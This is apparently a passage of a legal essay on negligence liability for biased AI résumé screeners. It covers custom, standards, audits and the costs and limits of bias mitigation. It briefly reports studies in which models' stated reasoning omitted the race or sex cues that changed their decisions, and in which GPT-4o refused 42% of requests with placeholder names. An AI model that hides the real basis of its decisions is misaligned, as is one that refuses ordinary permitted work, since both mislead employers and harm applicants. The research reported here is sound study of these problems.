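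A developer can't test every combination of traits. Two sexes, five racial groups, two age bands and two disability categories make 40 groups. With 20,000 applicants, that averages 500 people per group, and some groups would be far smaller. A developer could reasonably start with combinations flagged in earlier research and those large enough to measure, then investigate others if there are complaints about them.

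### Uses the developer did not intend

The developer of a general-purpose model has good reason to expect that employers will screen résumés with it, because many researchers have tested such models for that purpose. Terms of service that forbid automated hiring may help to show care, but the use is still foreseeable if the developer knows that customers ignore the ban. Colorado's repealed law was narrower, since it limited a developer's duty to intended and contracted uses.

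Customers can also introduce bias through their own wording. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models and found that job advertisements written in assertive, stereotypically masculine language lowered the scores of female candidates, while coded exclusionary language lowered the scores of non-white candidates. The effect depended mainly on telling the model each candidate's group explicitly, so it may be weaker with ordinary résumés. A developer can foresee that employers will paste in their own advertisements, and it can test a varied sample even though it can't predict every one.

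More distant uses are harder to predict. Suppose a landlord adapts the résumé screener to choose tenants. The developer probably had no reason to test for housing discrimination at launch. But if the developer's sales staff then help the landlord set the system up, that discrimination becomes foreseeable too.

### Knowledge before and after release

A developer has actual knowledge of a bias if it has found or been told of the bias. It has constructive knowledge if a reasonable developer in its position would have found the bias. Published audits are most useful to a claimant for proving constructive knowledge, because the developer need not have read them.

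*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) reports that some lawyers who filed briefs containing fake court decisions said they hadn't known that AI could invent cases. That excuse has become much weaker since 2024, when the American Bar Association and several state authorities began telling lawyers to learn the technology's limitations before using it. Professional discipline has its own rules, but a developer who claimed in 2026 never to have heard of bias in hiring models would be even less convincing.

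The biases a developer should foresee also change after release. Suppose its pre-launch tests found no gap, but an employer discovers the nine-point gap in March and reports it. The developer now has actual knowledge of a possible problem. It should check whether the difference is justified, warn other customers if necessary and consider a correction. Selling the same version without investigating would be much harder to defend than the original launch. Hilbert compares this duty to that of parents who must supervise their child after learning that the child is bullying others online.

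One rejected applicant's complaint reveals little about a group, but ten complaints about career breaks give the developer something specific to test. A developer with many customers could also combine their selection rates and detect a pattern that no single employer would notice, if its contracts let it collect the data.

Selbst sees some hope in this kind of experience. Staff who used an AI tool to detect sepsis in the Duke hospital system gradually learned how to work with it, and such lessons can become part of reasonable care. But companies keep their failures secret, a lesson from one setting may not apply in another, and models change quickly. Across three OpenAI models, Gao and colleagues measured a race gap that favored white names in 2023 and Black names in 2024, and they found no significant gap in 2026.

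### The incentive not to test

Some firms may prefer not to test for bias, because a test result they ignore can count against them. A firm that never tested can at least say that it didn't know about the bias, and an applicant would have to reconstruct what a test would have found.

In the earlier example, the employer's comparison costs $10,000 and has a one-in-four chance of leading it to spend $200,000 on Precaution A, so testing costs $60,000 on average. Without the test, the employer has a one-in-four chance of causing $600,000 in avoidable harm, or $150,000 on average. If it would owe nothing after taking Precaution A, testing saves it money only when it would otherwise expect to pay for more than 40% of that harm. Few rejected applicants sue, so an employer that cares only about money might well skip the test.

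Constructive knowledge reduces the incentive not to test, because a court can find that a reasonable firm would have tested. Páez's reversal of the burden of proof would reduce it further by making untested systems harder to defend. But if any precaution satisfied the court, firms might choose tests they were sure to pass. The models that Vohra and Ravikiran studied always declared a tie when they ranked identical applications under different names. A developer could report that as a perfect score, even though it reveals almost nothing about how the model ranks real applicants. A court would therefore have to examine the quality of the test, as California's employment regulations already allow.

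Secrecy also leaves other firms less informed. Páez compares abandoned hiring models to unpublished early drug trials. Researchers who don't know about earlier failures will underestimate the danger of similar drugs. The public learned about Amazon's recruiting tool only because insiders spoke to Reuters. Páez suggests that employers publish reports on their models, including the limitations of previous versions and how they addressed those limitations. These reports would inform other firms, but they would also give claimants more evidence, so firms are unlikely to publish them voluntarily without some protection.

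Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that tests itself for discrimination and takes appropriate corrective action can keep the results from being used against it in a discrimination case. This privilege covers tests that generate new information, such as sending in fictitious applicants, but not analyses of existing loan files. Running invented applications through a credit model might qualify. Title VII has no equivalent privilege, so a firm that tests a hiring model should assume that applicants' lawyers may eventually see the results.

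## What does industry custom prove?

American courts let juries hear evidence of custom, the usual practice in a trade, but a firm that followed custom can still be negligent. For example, a developer that never tested its screener for bias could be negligent even if its competitors didn't test theirs either.

### Tugboats and shower doors

The rule comes from a shipwreck case reproduced in Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. An evening broadcast had predicted stronger winds, and four other tows had taken shelter at the Delaware Breakwater. The crews of the two tugs missed the broadcast because the only radios aboard were the masters' own and didn't work. The tugs' owner could point out that only one towing line supplied its crews with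 radios.

Learned Hand, who later wrote the *Carroll Towing* opinion, held the tugs responsible anyway. A reliable radio cost little, and the crew of a tug towing half a mile of heavy barges had no other way to learn of such dangers. Hand accepted that prudent practice is usually common practice, but wrote that an entire trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new equipment. Courts therefore ultimately decide what care requires.

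That sentence went further than the facts required. Hand found no custom either way, because some tugs had radios and some did not, and he was content to say that the careful owners were right. He also called the tugs unseaworthy, not negligent, though later courts apply the rule to negligence. AI bias is closer to this divided practice than to a uniform custom, since some developers compare results by group and others don't.

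The leading New York decision is *Trimarco v. Klein* (Fuchsberg, 1982). Vincent Trimarco, a tenant in the Bronx, was severely cut in 1976 when his glass bathtub door shattered. Safety glass had been common in such doors since the early 1950s, and the building's managing agent agreed that landlords had customarily chosen it for new or replacement doors since at least 1965. Trimarco's landlords had left the old glass in place. A jury awarded him $240,000.

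New York's highest court held that this evidence was enough to support a finding of negligence. A custom need not be universal, as long as it is well enough defined that someone in the trade should know about it. But jurors must still decide whether the custom is reasonable. Fuchsberg thought custom persuasive partly because it reflects many people's experience, and partly because it shows that a precaution is practical and gives others a chance to learn of it. For bias testing, custom will probably be most useful as evidence of what is practical. If three vendors compare selection rates before every release, a fourth would struggle to argue that doing so is impractical.

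The two decisions differ in emphasis. Hand was willing to treat a careful minority as the standard, while the trial judge in Trimarco's case told jurors that one landlord's safer practice "does not establish a standard", and the higher court approved. The difference matters less once cost is considered, because Hand had already found that radios were cheap and effective. If one developer buys Precaution B, the $250,000 correction of old performance ratings, its competitors can't argue that the correction is impossible, though they can still argue that it isn't worth the money.

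Trimarco still had to go through a second trial. The first jury had heard about a state law requiring safety glass in doors installed after July 1973, and his door was older. The court ruled that the jury shouldn't have heard about a statute that didn't protect Trimarco. But it added that doors installed under the statute could have been evidence of a growing custom. By the same reasoning, a judge in Ohio might keep New York City's hiring-audit law from a jury but admit evidence that many employers now run such audits.

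### How courts use written standards

Regulators, trade groups and bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) turn some customs into written standards. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) examined 107 decisions that discuss such standards. They searched the legal database Westlaw for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability", read the results, and kept the cases that substantively discussed the standard's relevance. They concluded that compliance is almost never conclusive and that noncompliance is rarely enough by itself.

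The survey's cases are not a random sample, and Hurwitz and Lu don't report how often complying defendants won, so "almost never" is a reader's judgment rather than a rate. Many of the cases concern ladders, forklifts and other machinery, and the survey describes none involving a biased algorithm. According to the article, ChatGPT looked for patterns in the case summaries and drafted the two main parts, which were then revised by hand. At least one footnote combines two different cases under one name. The main conclusion is still credible because it agrees with Hand, Fuchsberg and the Restatement.

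A standard's effect depends largely on what a party is trying to prove with it. Besides the questions of feasibility and knowledge, which turn on dates, the survey includes attempts to prove:

- That the defendant was careless. In a 2022 case in Georgia, jurors could weigh ISO standards as one factor, but the judge would not tell them that a violation was automatically a breach.
- That the defendant misled people. In 2023 a court allowed expert opinion that a company had promoted its compliance with a standard without testing for it. A vendor that advertises its screener as passing the four-fifths rule, but has never calculated the ratio, would be in the same position.
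- That the injured person was at fault. An Ohio court excluded a standard on the use of hammers because jurors might have thought that it bound the person holding the hammer.
- That the defendant doesn't deserve punishment. Courts have generally refused punitive damages against companies that complied with the relevant standards, since compliance is evidence that a company did not consciously disregard the danger.

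The last use may be the most valuable to an AI developer. A certificate is unlikely to defeat a negligence claim, but it could keep a modest award from becoming very large.

The standard also has to fit the defendant. Federal workplace safety rules are addressed to employers, and courts disagree about whether a claimant can cite them against the manufacturer of a machine. The four-fifths rule raises the same problem because it comes from guidelines on employers' selection procedures, so a developer could object when a rejected applicant relies on it. The applicant's best answer is that the developer sold the screener to employers knowing they would have to worry about the rule.

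Whether compliance with industry standards is relevant evidence depends on the type of claim. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2023 that manufacturers in strict-liability design cases can't use it to show that a product was safe, because those cases are about the product, not the manufacturer's conduct. Negligence cases are about conduct, so the same evidence is relevant there. Legislatures can give standards more force, as Colorado did with its now-repealed presumption of reasonable care, but they must do so expressly.

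### What the main AI standards require

The best-known American document is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical guidance. The framework is voluntary and covers every industry and use. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Several of these functions cover bias, and one of the framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI is that it is fair, with harmful biases managed.

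A firm that follows the framework identifies who might be affected, evaluates fairness and bias, and documents the results. NIST lets each organization decide how much risk to tolerate. Under NIST's *Measure*, guidance that accompanies the framework, a firm should also document any risk it will not or cannot measure. So a developer could follow the framework without measuring disability bias, as long as it documented that decision.

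NIST's supplement on generative AI is more concrete. The version reposted by myctrl.tools suggests choosing benchmarks that suit the system's use, assessing systemic bias, and identifying the groups that the system might affect. It doesn't set a score that a model has to reach.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for how organizations manage AI, and outside auditors can certify compliance. To comply, a firm must adopt an AI policy, assess risks and effects on individuals and groups, audit itself and correct problems. Hurwitz and Lu compare the standard to a quality system and expect lawyers to dispute compliance using internal documents, audit trails and expert interpretation. The certificate covers the management system, so it does not guarantee that any particular model treats groups equally.

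IEEE 7003 deals specifically with bias. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, published it in January 2025. A developer following the standard keeps a "bias profile", a record of its decisions about bias over the life of a system. The developer identifies the people the system may affect, checks whether the data represent them, states which uses it has validated the system for, and watches for changes after release. IEEE 7003 comes closer than the other two to what an expert witness would want to see.

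None of the three sets a maximum gap between groups. The developer in the running example could follow them all, discover the nine-point gap, record it, have a senior manager accept it, and still sell the screener. It could then use its records to rebut a charge that it never looked for a gap, but not to justify omitting Precaution A, which was worth three times its cost.

Leaving a numerical limit out of these standards is defensible, because the right measure of fairness depends on the use, and a single limit would be too strict where qualifications really differ and too lax where they don't. But without a limit, compliance is much stronger evidence of a firm's diligence than of its product's fairness.

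### What developers and employers actually do

A written standard is weak evidence of custom if few firms follow it. For general-purpose models, the most accessible evidence of practice is the system card, a report that a developer publishes alongside a new model. Hurwitz and Lu call these reports "quasi-standard" documents and expect courts to trust them less than mature engineering standards.

In 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reported results on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). Each BBQ item describes two people and asks a question that invites a stereotype. In one, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book a ride, and the model has to say who was uncomfortable using the phone. If the text gives no clue, the correct answer is that nobody can tell. Other versions give enough information to answer, which helps detect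 models that choose "can't tell" even when the answer is clear.

When two leading developers report the same test and a federal agency suggests it, a custom has at least begun. But BBQ tests for stereotyped answers to multiple-choice questions, and neither card included selection rates by group for résumé screening. A model could score almost perfectly on BBQ and still advance 30% of one group and 21% of another. NIST itself suggested benchmarks that suit the use.

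Developers can't easily argue that testing a model's decisions for bias is impractical. In 2023 Anthropic researchers published a method in which a model makes 70 kinds of decisions, including hiring and lending, while the researchers vary the age, sex and race of the person concerned. A claimant would offer that work as the kind of evidence of practicality Fuchsberg described. The defense would reply that publishing a research method is different from running it before every release, and that one company's experiment doesn't establish an industry custom.

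New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an employer that uses a covered hiring tool to have an independent auditor calculate selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary and repeat the audit each year if it continues to use the tool. The law sets no passing score and doesn't require auditors to examine age or disability.

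Few employers have published the required disclosures. For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may have had no tool that the law covers, since it applies only to tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do.

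Enforcement gave companies little reason to be cautious. New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

An employer that never audited could cite these numbers to argue that auditing is not customary. That argument would be fairly strong if custom decided the case. It is weak under Hand's rule, because the published audits prove that employers can calculate selection rates, and a low rate of disclosure despite a legal duty to disclose looks more like lagging than considered judgment.

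### A firm's own policies

Where outside practice is this limited, a developer's internal rules may be the most specific standard in the case. Courts in the survey treated such rules as relevant but not decisive. A policy can help a firm that followed it. Hurwitz and Lu cite a 2006 Massachusetts decision for the point that violating one's own safety practice can be evidence of negligence when doing so increases the risk.

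Suppose a developer's policy requires staff to refer any selection-rate gap above five points to a review committee within 30 days, but they find a nine-point gap and don't refer it for a year. The policy is good evidence that the firm knew such gaps were dangerous and thought it could afford a review. If the firm had followed NIST's advice and recorded a risk tolerance of five points, it would have supplied the threshold that the national and international standards leave out.

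The inference is weaker when a policy is ambitious. A developer that aims for a gap of one point and reaches two may still have been more careful than any other in the industry. Judges should let the developer explain whether its rule was the minimum it considered safe or a goal it hoped to reach. Otherwise developers will write vague policies, which would leave applicants with less protection and jurors with less evidence.

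Claimants sometimes argue that a firm took on a legal duty to follow a policy by adopting it. Courts usually require proof that someone relied on the policy or that the firm's conduct increased the risk. In 2017 a federal court in Kansas rejected such a theory in litigation over purely economic losses from genetically modified corn. That decision would not help applicants rejected by an AI model, since most of them have never read the developer's policies and their losses are also largely economic.

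### Standards that came later

Standards and models change quickly, so a lawsuit over a 2024 screener may reach trial after newer standards have taken effect. The survey includes two cases on how a claimant can use such later standards. In 2002 Mississippi's Supreme Court held that an IEEE standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry widely knew in 1974. In 2008 a federal appeals court let an expert use a later stability standard to support the claim that a safer design had been feasible.

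What people knew is a separate question from what they could have built. A claimant couldn't rely solely on IEEE 7003, published in 2025, to prove that a developer knew about hiring bias in 2024, and wouldn't need to, since *Gender Shades* and many other studies were already public. The claimant could use the standard to support expert evidence that a developer could have kept a bias profile in 2024, but the expert would still have to explain that the necessary data and methods existed then.

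A developer's later corrections raise a similar problem. If a 2026 update closes most of the gap, a claimant will want to cite it as proof that the developer was careless with the original. American rules of evidence generally forbid this, so that firms aren't punished for fixing things, but may allow evidence of the repair when the defendant denies that it was feasible. Hurwitz and Lu expect these disputes to become routine because AI products change so often.

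Firms also can't assume that the law will always judge them by the customs at launch. Fuchsberg let jurors decide whether the low price and growing use of safety glass meant that a once reasonably safe door no longer was. An employer that bought a screener in 2023 and still uses it in 2026 resembles the landlord who left the old door in place, as does a developer that runs the model on its own servers. A developer that sold a copy outright and can't update it has a better case for being judged by what was reasonable at the time of sale.

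### Would a malpractice standard be better?

For doctors and lawyers, custom usually counts for much more. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) explains that jurors in professional malpractice cases consider only whether the defendant departed from the profession's customary practice. They may not decide that the custom itself was unreasonable, so plaintiffs normally can't use Hand's argument that a whole industry may lag behind reasonable care.

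Choi would reserve the malpractice standard for work that depends on subjective judgment, carries a high risk of bad outcomes and serves a vital social function. In 2024 he thought that building AI models met only part of this test, because AI had not yet become essential in the way other software had, and deep learning was likely to produce more agreement among experts than conventional programming does. He favored strict liability for the near term. Once AI became part of ordinary life, courts could apply the malpractice standard where experts disagree and ordinary reasonable care where they agree.

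That division works fairly well for bias. Experts disagree about whether a screener should equalize selection rates or error rates, and a jury has no obvious way to settle the question. A malpractice standard would protect a developer that chose either measure for reasons its peers accept. But the NIST and IEEE documents both call for some evaluation of bias, so under Choi's scheme a developer that didn't compare groups at all should face the ordinary standard.

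The objection to deferring to custom is that a profession can be wrong for a long time. The race multiplier in the kidney formula, for example, was accepted medical practice for years. Courts have occasionally made exceptions to this deference in medical cases. Go Syfert notes a 1974 decision in which a Washington court found eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a glaucoma test, although the profession did not routinely test people that young.

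Medicine also has licensing boards that can discipline a doctor whom a jury finds not liable. AI engineers have no equivalent, and Hurwitz and Lu found no strong sign that courts defer to technology companies the way they defer to physicians. If courts adopted a malpractice standard for AI now, they would be deferring to practices that are only a few years old and were set by the likely defendants.

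### When custom is thin or weakening

Standards usually become important in court after an industry has learned from decades of accidents what works. AI standards were written much earlier in the industry's development, so jurors have less reason to trust them. Neither side can argue that the standards reflect long experience, whether to defend a developer that followed them or to fault one that ignored them.

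A standard of care can exist even when industry custom is thin. Hand found no settled practice among tug owners and still held the tugs responsible, noting that a radio was cheap and gave their tows great protection. The $10,000 comparison of selection rates in the running example is worth its cost whether or not any other employer makes it. Without settled custom, though, experts have to justify their benchmarks instead of citing an accepted one. Some courts let them borrow an equivalent standard from a neighboring field if they explain the choice. For a résumé screener, the long-established rules for validating employment tests are an obvious candidate. Courts may not let experts testify about a standard they haven't applied to the facts.

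Industry custom can also weaken. In July 2025 the White House instructed NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. NIST is revising the document and will update the accompanying guidance afterward. The instruction did not mention bias testing, so the provisions on measuring bias may survive. If they don't, there will be one fewer official document recommending bias testing for developers to follow and claimants to cite.

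The weight given to a change in practice should depend on the reason for it. If developers stopped using a benchmark because it failed to predict how models treat real applicants, that would be evidence that the test wasn't worth its cost. If they stopped because an agency had deleted a paragraph, the test would cost no more than before, and losing interviews would harm applicants just as much. The earlier practice would still prove that developers could run the test. A developer that abandons a test should therefore record what it learned from the test and what, if anything, it now uses instead.

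## How well do bias mitigation methods work, and what do they cost?

A claimant who says a developer should have taken a precaution has to show that it would have helped. A court applying the Hand formula would also need an estimate of the precaution's burden. Industry custom doesn't establish either, so the court would rely mainly on experiments.

To reduce bias in a scoring model, a developer can change the training data, the training process or the finished model's outputs. Options for language models also include adding instructions to the prompt and editing the model's internal calculations. The firm that trained a model can use any of these methods, but an employer that buys a finished product can use only a few.

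### Changing the training data

If managers underrated the protected group, the direct remedy is to correct the ratings. In Precaution B of the running example, experts review past employees' work, and the developer trains the model on the experts' judgments. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that data close enough to an unbiased world could end the conflict between fairness and accuracy, but it warns that relabeling can be subjective and hard to carry out. Experts also can't review the work of people the employer never hired.

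Deleting the protected trait is much cheaper to implement but much less useful, because proxies for the trait remain in the data. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021) summarizes earlier research in which deletion often failed to reduce bias, and sometimes increased it, while making models less accurate.

Reweighting keeps every record but gives some of them more influence over training. Suppose a developer has records of 1,000 past employees from each group, and managers rated 300 of the reference group and 210 of the protected group as suitable. A standard formula produces these weights:

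| | Reference group | Protected group |
|---|---|---|
| Rated suitable | 300 people, weight 0.85 | 210 people, weight 1.21 |
| Rated unsuitable | 700 people, weight 1.06 | 790 people, weight 0.94 |

Managers rated 25.5% of all these employees as suitable. If ratings did not depend on group, each group would have 255 employees rated suitable, so each of the 210 in the protected group has a weight of 255 / 210 = 1.21. After weighting, both groups have the same share of employees rated suitable.

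The weights don't show which of the 790 employees the managers misjudged. If the groups' qualifications really differed, the model would also learn something false from the weights. To use the weights, the developer has to know each person's group and retrain the model.

*Where to Intervene?* (2026) compared bias mitigation methods on artificial data generated to protect people's privacy. Reweighting noticeably reduced the selection-rate gap and kept accuracy close to that of the uncorrected model. A method that transformed the data more heavily consistently lost a lot of accuracy. The benefit of reweighting depends on which measure of fairness the developer is trying to improve, according to *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025).

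### Constraints during training

Training normally adjusts a model to make its prediction errors as small as possible. A developer can add a limit on the difference between groups. Lamba and colleagues tested a version that works like this:

minimize prediction error, subject to | miss rate for group 1 − miss rate for group 2 | ≤ 0.0001

The miss rate is the share of suitable people whom the model rejects. This limit allows the groups' miss rates to differ by at most 0.01 percentage points. Other versions replace the fixed limit with a penalty that grows with the gap.

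*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports that these methods typically achieve the best balance between accuracy and fairness because the model learns both together. Samad and colleagues, most of whom work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, an advocacy group, used a related method in their mortgage models. They report that it reduced racial disparities in approvals by 13% and borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20%, without making the system less accurate.

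To add a fairness constraint during training, a firm must control the training process and pay to retrain the model. The model can then satisfy the constraint on its training data but violate it on new applicants. When Lamba and colleagues compared bias mitigation methods on four real public policy problems, only separate cut-off scores for each group reduced disparities every time.

### Adjusting the cut-off

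A developer or employer can leave the model unchanged and lower the cut-off score for the group it underrates. This requires only the scores and each applicant's group. In hiring, though, using a protected trait this way is legally risky.

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, tested the approach on four programs with limited resources. The programs offered mental health outreach to people at risk of jail in Kansas, inspected rental housing in California, supported students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador, and helped American teachers whose funding appeals might fail. For each program, they measured the share of people in need it would reach. Before adjustment, that share was at least 50% higher for one group than for the other, and in El Salvador the disparity was as large as 250%.

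The researchers chose cut-offs using data from one period and tested them on a later one. The disparities shrank substantially, and precision, the share of selected people who were in need, never changed by more than one percentage point. In the Kansas program, the share of people in need whom the original models reached was 40% to 100% higher among white people than among Black people, and the new cut-offs made the shares almost equal. Results for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the population, were less stable.

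These programs provided help, and they could check their predictions against recorded events such as jail bookings. An employer usually has only managers' ratings, so it can't be as confident that a corrected screener is still choosing good employees.

Later work strengthened the case for simple adjustments. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) compared more than 11,000 trained models on 11 tasks and found that adjusting the outputs of the most accurate model could match any other method's best combination of accuracy and equal error rates. *Where to Intervene?* also found that output adjustments reduced disparities most consistently. A claimant can cite these results against a developer who argues that fairness would have required years of new research.

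### Harm to other groups and gains that disappear

Suppose the reference group in the running example also has 20,000 applicants and the employer can't add interviews. If both groups were selected at the same rate, 25.5%, the protected group would get 900 more interviews and the reference group 900 fewer.

Some methods are worse because nobody gains. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) describes a study of image and text models in which bias mitigation harmed the best-off group without benefiting the worst-off. An employer could close the nine-point gap in the same way, by cutting the reference group's selection rate from 30% to 21%. The protected group would get no additional interviews, so under the Hand formula this change would avoid almost none of the loss. A developer should therefore report each group's results as well as the gap between them.

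Improvements can also disappear when the applicants change. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show that a complex enough rule can be perfectly accurate on one set of past applicants and have no disparity on another. Such a rule only reproduces known answers and may be useless for new applicants. In their experiments, however, training many models and choosing among them sometimes reduced disparities on new data without a loss in performance. A court should give little weight to a correction that the developer tested only on the data used to design it.

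### Telling a language model to be fair

An employer that uses a language model through someone else's service can't retrain the model, but can add an instruction to ignore race and sex. This takes minutes and worked well in early experiments. Karvonen and Marks tested whether it still works under realistic conditions. They tried four instructions, from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed explanation of fair hiring, and averaged the results.

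With simple prompts, the instructions nearly eliminated bias. When the researchers added information about Meta from its careers page, the gap in favor of Black candidates rose from two to 11 percentage points in one open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Three leading commercial models developed gaps of six to nine points. These gaps vanished when the commercial models had to reason before answering, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing Meta's language about diversity made little difference.

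A 2026 experiment also found that instructing models to ignore gender did little to reduce bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* tested two remedies on five models, which scored 60 résumés in a Japanese format under male and female names. Without the instruction, women scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. When the models were explicitly told to disregard name and gender, women still scored 0.14 points higher, and the reduction was not statistically significant. A different wording might have worked better.

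Asking a model to explain itself doesn't reliably reduce bias either. Tan and colleagues tested 18 models with and without asking them for reasons. On a scale from zero to one, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups rose from 0.065 to 0.072 when models compared two résumés, and from 0.063 to 0.072 when they scored résumés separately. Bias fell in some models and rose in others.

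The explanations also tend to omit the bias. Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either trait. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) used the same collection of résumés to test seven models that reasoned before deciding. Five favored women and five favored candidates with typically Black names, mostly by three to five percentage points. The study counted a bias only if the model cited it in at most 30% of the decisions that changed.

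A human reviewer may not notice a model's bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with a biased AI's help and followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. The paper's own results suggest that employers can reduce bias by rewriting their job advertisements. Cooperative wording partly reversed the penalty that assertive wording imposed on women, although the job titles changed along with the wording.

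### Hiding names and other cues

Removing names works better than telling a model to ignore them. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, an automatic filter replaced every name and eliminated nearly all of the preference for women. This was almost guaranteed, because the male and female versions of each résumé differed only in the name. The result shows that the filter worked, but not how much it would reduce bias with real résumés, which contain other clues to gender.

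As a side effect, GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests in which the filter replaced the name with a placeholder. An employer that installed such a filter without testing it could lose many applications.

Tan and colleagues took résumés without names, removed other details in stages, and had a model guess each candidate's ethnicity and sex. The model's score for guessing ethnicity, where 1 is perfect, stayed at about 0.97 or higher as long as the résumés listed the candidates' languages, and fell to 0.13 when those were removed too. Activities, volunteering and hobbies revealed sex in a similar way. An employer could hide hobbies without losing much useful information, but it may need to know which languages a candidate speaks.

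College names pose the same problem. Karvonen and Marks removed candidates' names from résumés and added membership in a college's alumni group. Models favored candidates linked to historically Black colleges over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

### Fine-tuning and edits inside the model

Fine-tuning changes a language model by training it further on selected examples. A model's developer can do this, and so can an employer using an open-weight model. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in fine-tuning explain the shifts in racial bias across OpenAI's models, but they compared finished models and didn't test this directly. If they are right, developers can greatly reduce bias through training, but they can also overshoot.

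Karvonen and Marks tried a more targeted method that requires no retraining. As a language model reads a résumé, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers gave the models artificial cases that differed by race or sex and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the averages gave them a direction, *u*, associated with the trait. They then found the midpoint, *b*, between the two groups along that direction. While the model screened résumés, they changed each activation *v* as follows:

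new *v* = *v* − (position of *v* along *u* − *b*) × *u*

For example, if the two groups average 2 and 6 along this direction, the midpoint is 4. The edit moves an activation at 5 to 4 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, so it removes much of the information about the trait, whatever its source. It reduced even the bias associated with college names, which the researchers had not used to derive the directions. They had used cases that stated or implied race and sex in other ways.

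In all four open-weight models, the edits reduced gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points, and usually to less than one. The models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1, 0.5, 1.1 and 3.7 points. MMLU doesn't measure how well a model picks employees, so an employer would still have to check that. The researchers tested only for gaps between Black and white candidates and between men and women.

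Later research on similar edits is less encouraging:

- *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) tested systems that make recommendations. Edits reduced a measure of gender bias inside two models by a factor of three to eight, but bias in the actual recommendations sometimes increased.
- *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tracked 67 behaviors in three models and found that changing one behavior often changed others. The side effects were fairly predictable, so a developer could look for them in advance.
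- *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that no current method of this kind offered a better balance of benefits and side effects than simply instructing the model.

The last two papers cover many behaviors besides bias, so they don't refute the hiring results. They suggest that a developer should test an edited model thoroughly before selling it. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (November 2026) proposes a method that lets developers vary the strength of the correction. They must choose the strength by experiment, because stronger corrections can make the model less accurate.

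An employer can't edit a commercial model that it can access only through the developer's service. If the employer's data are tables of numbers and categories, it may not need a language model at all. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found that, on such data, conventional mitigation methods consistently outperformed methods based on language models.

### What the methods cost

Computing costs are the easiest to document. Arcuschin and colleagues spent $5,043 on model services to test seven models on hiring, lending and university admissions, at January 2026 prices. Their estimates for a new test of one model, with 1,000 applications and 100 possible biases, add up to between $90 and $550. Each test decision cost about 0.15 cents on average. At that rate, an employer could run two versions of each of 20,000 résumés through a screener for about $60, although the most expensive model cost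 nearly 50 times as much to run as the cheapest.

These figures exclude salaries. If the comparison of selection rates in the running example costs $10,000, nearly all of that would pay for people to design the test, check the data and interpret the results. Automation doesn't eliminate this work. Arcuschin and colleagues had a model check their automatically generated tests, and it rejected 42% of the proposed biases because the test versions differed in more than the intended trait. They still leave users to decide which of the remaining effects are unfair.

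Reweighting, training constraints and separate cut-offs all require data on each person's group. Some applicants won't give this information, and results for small groups are unreliable, as they were for Hispanic people in the Kansas program. New expert ratings are likely to be the most expensive data, since the cost grows with every employee the experts review.

Delay matters too. A lender may wait years to learn whether a corrected model predicts repayment well, and even then will know only about the people who received loans, as Laufer and colleagues point out. In the running example, the protected group loses 150 interviews, worth $150,000, every month that the nine-point gap continues. A developer that needs six months to retrain its model should therefore consider a partial fix in the meantime.

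Lost accuracy may cost an employer little. Suppose again that both groups have 20,000 applicants, so the screener advances 10,200 people. If its precision fell by one percentage point, the employer would interview 102 more unsuitable people. At $200 per interview, that would cost $20,400 a year, plus the cost of any worse hires, whereas closing one point of the gap is worth $200,000.

### Which omissions would be hard to defend?

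A developer would struggle to defend never testing its model for group differences, because computing is so cheap and every other choice depends on the results. A developer that guessed which group its model disfavors could make the bias worse. It should also retest after each correction. An employer should ask to see the results, since *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* cites research finding that vendors of hiring tools often fail to substantiate their claims about bias mitigation.

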